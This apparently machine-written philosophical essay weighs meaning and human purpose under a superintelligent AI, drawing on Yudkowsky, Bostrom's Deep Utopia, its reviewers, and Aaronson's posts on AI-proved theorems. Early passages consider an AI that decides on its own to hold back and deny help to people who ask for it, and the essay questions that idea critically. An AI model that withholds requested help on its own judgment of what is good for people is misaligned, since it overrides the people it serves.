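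The AI could heal the blister too, so there has to be a reason for it not to. The rule about urgent problems gives only part of the answer, because it doesn't cover how to weigh one person's harm against another person's achievement, or how to add up small harms. Mild loneliness among a billion people has low severity but enormous scope, and it isn't clear whether the AI should cure it or leave people to find each other.

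A natural amendment would be to let the person with the problem decide whether to call the AI. Yudkowsky had reason to resist this, because he thought that offering people a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they always refuse. If he is right, the AI in his better world might have to deny help to some people who would ask for it. I find this the hardest part of his view to accept, and he doesn't say how the AI should explain its refusal to them.

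Neither Yudkowsky nor his colleague Nate Soares seems to have abandoned the general approach. In October 2022 Soares wrote that a future without superintelligence would be drastically worse than one with a friendly superintelligence, but that the superintelligence would not necessarily do everything. He found it entirely plausible that it would set up some guardrails and then hand many choices about the future back to people.

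The blogger jdp took a much darker view of this kind of future in *Varieties of Doom* (2025). He describes a plan, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and like-minded writers, in which humanity lives on an AI's handouts and invents ever more elaborate games with its help, largely to distract itself from no longer having an independent destiny. This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who wanted people's choices to have real consequences and didn't think a series of games made a life. But jdp is right that people would depend on the AI's continued willingness to hold back. Their efforts would matter only because it held back. Otherwise they would live in what Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* calls a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort serves no practical need.

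## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and the harder version of the problem

Yudkowsky's answer depends on an AI that leaves some things for people to do. Bostrom drops that condition in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He had written about how advanced AI might go wrong in *Superintelligence* (2014), and here he supposes that it goes right and brings about the post-instrumental world. The book has no single thesis and consists mostly of lectures that a fictional, older Bostrom gives over a week. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he said he was trying to think through what utopia would involve, including the parts that seem repellent, rather than to sell it.

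### From shallow to deep redundancy

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for a world in which machines do all the paid work. Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher who reviewed the book in 2024, reports that Bostrom would respond with a leisure culture, in which people learn to live well without jobs through hobbies, sport, nature, conversation and the arts.

In "deep redundancy", hobbies start to look pointless too. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, so nobody would need to exercise. An AI could edit new knowledge and skills straight into the brain, so nobody would need to study. People could still exercise or study for enjoyment, but someone who runs to stay healthy would lose her reason to run. According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, Bostrom finds that many activities people think they value for their own sake are partly practical, and become less attractive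 once they stop being useful.

Yudkowsky expected people to go on caring about friends, family, truth, art and freedom. Exercise isn't on that list, but it is relevant to his idea that runners want to win by their own strength, since the strength might now come from the robots. Learning is directly relevant to truth, because a seeker of truth has little left to do if an AI has already made every discovery within human reach and can install the results overnight.

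Family is also vulnerable. Bostrom suggests that a robot with endless patience could be a better parent than any human, and that parents who insisted on raising the child themselves would be putting their own wishes before the child's good. On friendship, the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, and he wondered whether that would be true next year. An AI could also make better art than any human. Freedom holds up best, because an AI that made all your choices would take away your freedom.

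None of this stops people from caring. A mother can still love a child raised by a machine. But Yudkowsky advised people to notice what they care about and then work out how to be effective, and deep redundancy makes the second step impossible.

Bostrom's utopians can also alter their own minds, so they needn't feel bad about being useless. In his review, the writer Calum Chace describes Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs, and still does after carving hundreds of thousands. His life is extremely boring, even though he never feels bored. If that is a defect, changing how people feel can't be the whole solution.

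### Five defences

Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. They are cumulative, so a reader who thinks pleasure isn't enough for a good life can add the next ring and see whether the two together are.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He suspects that it might turn out to be the most important thing of all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the availability of pleasure limits how bad deep utopia could be, since anyone who can't think of anything better to do can live in perfect bliss. The technology that provides this bliss could also make people feel that their lives were full of meaning. He thinks the remaining worry is that this feeling would be false.

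The second defence is "experience texture", which means that the pleasure comes from attending to something worthwhile, such as beauty, truth or goodness. Bostrom compares it to the traditional idea of heaven as the contemplation of God. Orwell said that roughly this kind of heaven would attract nobody. Bostrom allows that people might eventually exhaust even Shakespeare, but points out that they can keep enjoying tea. The 162,330th cup, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier.

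Neither of those defences requires any activity. The third is activity that is worth doing for its own sake, and the fourth, "artificial purpose", gives the activity a goal. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and a player who only wanted it there could carry it there by hand, so golfers make using a club part of the goal. Utopians could likewise take any task and make doing it without the AI's help part of the goal.

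The last defence is "sociocultural entanglement", the idea that people have reasons to do things themselves because of their ties to other people and to traditions. A present you made by hand expresses something that a better present from a machine would not. Greenberg's example was a wedding speech. An AI could write a good one in seconds, but the couple might be disappointed to learn that you had put no thought into it. Bostrom added that a tradition may not survive if robots perform the rituals.

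Bostrom expects many such reasons to become more noticeable. He calls them "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which the sun hides by day. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that emergencies draw attention away from everything else, though the similarity doesn't show that either man got the idea from the other. Bostrom goes a little further, because he thinks people would be right to give the quiet reasons more weight, much as their pupils widen at night.

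### Everest and the grandmother

Some people won't be satisfied unless they make a difference to somebody. For them, Alexander describes an arrangement in which A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest. If A can't become sad unaided, A can have the sadness artificially induced. B then has to climb to save A from sadness, and A has done B a favour by giving B a purpose.

Once A has made the pledge, B has a real reason to climb, because A will be sad if B stays at home. No machine can climb in B's place, since the pledge is about B. But A would have been content without the pledge. The climb only prevents a sadness that A set up, and both of them run the risk that B will fail. A friend who cared about A would surely ask A not to make the pledge.

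Yudkowsky's altruist would refuse to ask for more victims. B hasn't asked for one, and A is a volunteer, so the arrangement is much less objectionable than leaving strangers hungry. It still creates a need so that someone can have the satisfaction of meeting it, much as Yudkowsky's online quests of 2002 would have. Alexander finds the arrangement gimmicky.

In Bostrom's own, milder version on Clearer Thinking, A prefers that B personally do a certain thing, and B wants A's preferences satisfied. He called even this "a bit hokey", but thought subtler versions were common.

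Alexander gives a better example. Perhaps your hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her. Only you and your relatives can do that, and her reason for wanting it wasn't to give you something to do.

This suggests testing whether a need is manufactured by asking whether anyone would have it if nobody lacked a purpose. The grandmother would still want to be remembered, and a bride would still want her friend to write his own speech, but A would not want B to climb Everest. Golf also fails the test, but golfers don't claim to be helping anyone by playing.

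The needs that pass are mostly modest. Alexander doubts that the book offers anyone a way to make a unique and interesting contribution that directly affects many living people, though he fairly adds that most people don't make one now.

### Whether loving the good is enough

A life spent giving wedding speeches and remembering grandmothers might be pleasant without being very meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Hammerton explains that people in deep utopia would fall short of this standard if their efforts were entirely redundant, and that Bostrom acknowledges this.

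Bostrom replies that they could still be virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than anyone has today. He asks why that shouldn't be enough. He also proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", under which a person can have a meaningful life without actively producing good.

The child with the robot nanny is a hard case for this reply. If the parents adore the child and appreciate everything the nanny does, their lives could be very meaningful by Bostrom's standard. Many parents would still feel that something was missing, and they would probably say it was *doing* things for the child. Yudkowsky seems closer to Metz here, since he wanted altruists to think about effectiveness.

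Metz's condition may be easier to meet than it looks, though. On the fifth defence, people still have small ways of producing value that an AI can't take over. If the wedding speech pleases the couple because their friend wrote it, the friend has produced something good, and human effort isn't entirely redundant. The dispute is then about how much value a meaningful life has to produce, since a wedding speech produces far less than a cure for malaria.

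Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences may make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so a reader can't tell whether the exchange is worth making. Hammerton also objects that Bostrom presents one plausible theory on which utopian lives are meaningful but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Both objections seem right, although Hammerton concedes that Bostrom may not have intended to go so deeply into value theory.

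(Metz doesn't appear to have minded the disagreement. Bostrom's page for the book quotes him as calling it brilliant and hilarious.)

### Sport, religion and places without utopia

Alexander worries that deep utopia would spoil even the activities that Bostrom relies on. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If scientists did, a computer could predict exactly how much you would lift in two years from your genes and training plan. The only competitors would be a few people with ideal genes following the ideal plan, and one might lose only because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. Competition between people with robot bodies would be even worse, because whoever could afford the best body would win.

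Religion might suffer in a similar way. If people became clever enough to work out which religion was true and found that none was, religious purposes would disappear. If they found that one was true, Alexander thinks worship might come to feel like doing taxes. He also asks how anyone could pray without unmet needs, or atone for sins that a brain operation could remove.

The argument about sport is stronger against championships than against exercise. Most people who lift weights already know they will never win a medal, and even if their results could be forecast perfectly, they would still have to do the lifting themselves. The argument about religion is harder to answer, because many believers would not regard prayer as a hobby they could keep up after it had lost its purpose.

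Alexander liked without reservation the book's brief suggestion that people might set up zones without utopia. A climber who falls into a crevasse there can't call on the machines to carry her home, and if she dies, her death is permanent. He immediately wondered what should happen if she lies dying and shouts that she has changed her mind. The zone could have a safe word, but it isn't obvious whether the law should also permit zones without one.

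In these zones, as with Yudkowsky's AI that stays off the playing field, people's efforts matter because nothing more powerful will step in. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back in ordinary life and still save anyone in mortal danger. In a zone without a safe word, the AI lets people die, which his rule about urgent problems forbids. A safe word would satisfy the rule, but he also thought a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it.

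The zones would also bring back the need for human rescuers. If another climber falls and no machine is coming, somebody has to go down on a rope. That person's altruism would be as useful as any altruism today, but only because people had agreed to create the danger. Whether this is as bad as A's pledge depends on why the climbers went. If they wanted a real mountain, they didn't go there to give someone else a chance to rescue them.

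In one of Bostrom's parables, a rich man leaves his fortune to his portable heater, and the trustees use the money to make it superintelligent. According to Chace, the heater then refrains from intervening in human life. But Bostrom doesn't use the story to show what life would be like for the humans, and that is Alexander's biggest complaint about the book. It includes about fifty pages of letters concerning a fox, but none of its stories clearly takes place in deep utopia. Alexander wasn't sure he could write such a story himself and make the characters' lives look happy and meaningful from the outside. Egan's *Border Guards* comes fairly close, but its characters have no superintelligence to compete with.

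Robin Hanson doubted that such a story would have people like Bostrom in it. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he was more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in how a creature like himself might pass the time among them. He also thought Bostrom had given the future the values of a present-day left-wing academic. Bostrom says little in the book about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which have mattered greatly to other civilisations. Hanson compared this to people in the Soviet Union who hoped to find aliens because they thought beings that intelligent must be communists.

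The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's list, since truth, art and freedom are predictable choices for a modern Western writer. But the criticism is stronger against a prediction than against an attempt to decide what to aim for. Bostrom said on the podcast that somebody may eventually have to decide what people want from the future, and that he hoped they would read the book first. Whoever decides has to start from their own values, but they could still take Hanson's advice and consult people who care more about having grandchildren than about contemplating beauty.

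### Purpose after the machines' theorems

By 2025 the question was troubling some academics personally. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread about a world in which machines do all the work. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of the great prizes of life, and only one person or machine can be the first to make a given discovery.

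He decided that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think less of Fleming's life, because he would still have saved all those people. The example is persuasive only because the alien kept the penicillin to itself. An AI that discovered it first would presumably share it, so Fleming would have saved nobody.

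Lederman accepts that this would be a loss. He thinks serving other people's needs is good in itself, but denies that losing it would make the world worse overall. He calls it narcissism to regret the end of suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. He compares his feelings to those of the old people in the Italian valley where his wife's family lives, who grieve for the decline of the local dialects but don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

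He also disputes Bostrom's view of parenting, arguing that much of the care people give each other concerns small things, and that the value of giving it might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. For larger purposes he looks to "artificial projects", such as skiing to the South Pole, and to the work of becoming a particular kind of person, which he thinks no machine can take over. None of this consoles him much, because he trained to produce knowledge and would find it hard to be proud of merely acquiring it.

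Perhaps that reflects his upbringing more than it reflects utopia, as Lederman suspects. One of his commenters, Hyman Rosen, who had been retired for more than four years, said he was happy with films, books and video games and didn't look for meaning at all. Lederman pointed out that chess has never been more popular, decades after a computer beat the world champion. Another commenter, Jason Polak, replied that computers had made the world championship duller, which lends some support to Alexander's worry about sport.

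Mathematicians got a much stronger sense of what redundancy might be like in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 new results by its models. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that one was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had "cooked" her. Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once, but she had always believed the conjecture and could feel vindicated. She was already trying to understand the proof, which she found bizarre and horribly written, and she could imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, in which AI could check those ideas and carry them out.

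A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The group was in effect asking AI companies to hold back, and Yudkowsky's rule seems to support that request, because an unsolved conjecture rarely hurts anyone. Aaronson thought the position untenable. He said the group had given no reason why restraint would benefit the public and not just mathematicians' careers, and that nobody could enforce it anyway. He knew of no direct practical use for the results, but expected that some would follow once people understood the ideas. If he is right, leaving theorems for people to prove could delay benefits that nobody can estimate in advance, which makes the rule harder to apply than it seems.

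Others have tried to define the purpose of mathematicians who no longer have to find proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits he fears for his job, but he argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics rather than keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of the subject. Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn, opposes the use of LLMs on environmental and ethical grounds, so his proposal is unlikely to be meant as a defence of them.

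Aaronson (2026) made a similar point in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after an AI proved the hypothesis in November. The proof is more than 17 million lines of computer code, and he wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct its ideas themselves, which would probably take years.

Understanding is a good purpose for mathematicians in shallow redundancy, because a computer can produce a proof that nobody understands. In deep redundancy, the AI could make them understand it overnight. The mathematicians would then have to decide whether they had wanted to understand the proof or to work it out themselves, and only working it out would give them anything to do.

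Aaronson's post ends with Moshkovitz telling him that water was leaking in their house. He began to explain that many of the smartest people he knew expected the known world to end within 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak. Yudkowsky would presumably have agreed, since the leak needed fixing and nobody else was going to fix it.

### If the AI never holds back

Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree more about what the AI will do than about what is worth caring about. Yudkowsky's AI deals with the urgent problems and then holds back, so people can still be useful in the ordinary way. Bostrom asks what remains if human effort is never needed because a machine can always do the job better. His utopians can still take on difficult tasks, but they have to refuse the machine's help, as golfers refuse to carry the ball to the hole, or find someone who wants them in particular to do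 the task.

In Bostrom's world, a friend you cook dinner for could have had a better one at any time by asking, so yours makes a difference only if she would rather eat something you made.
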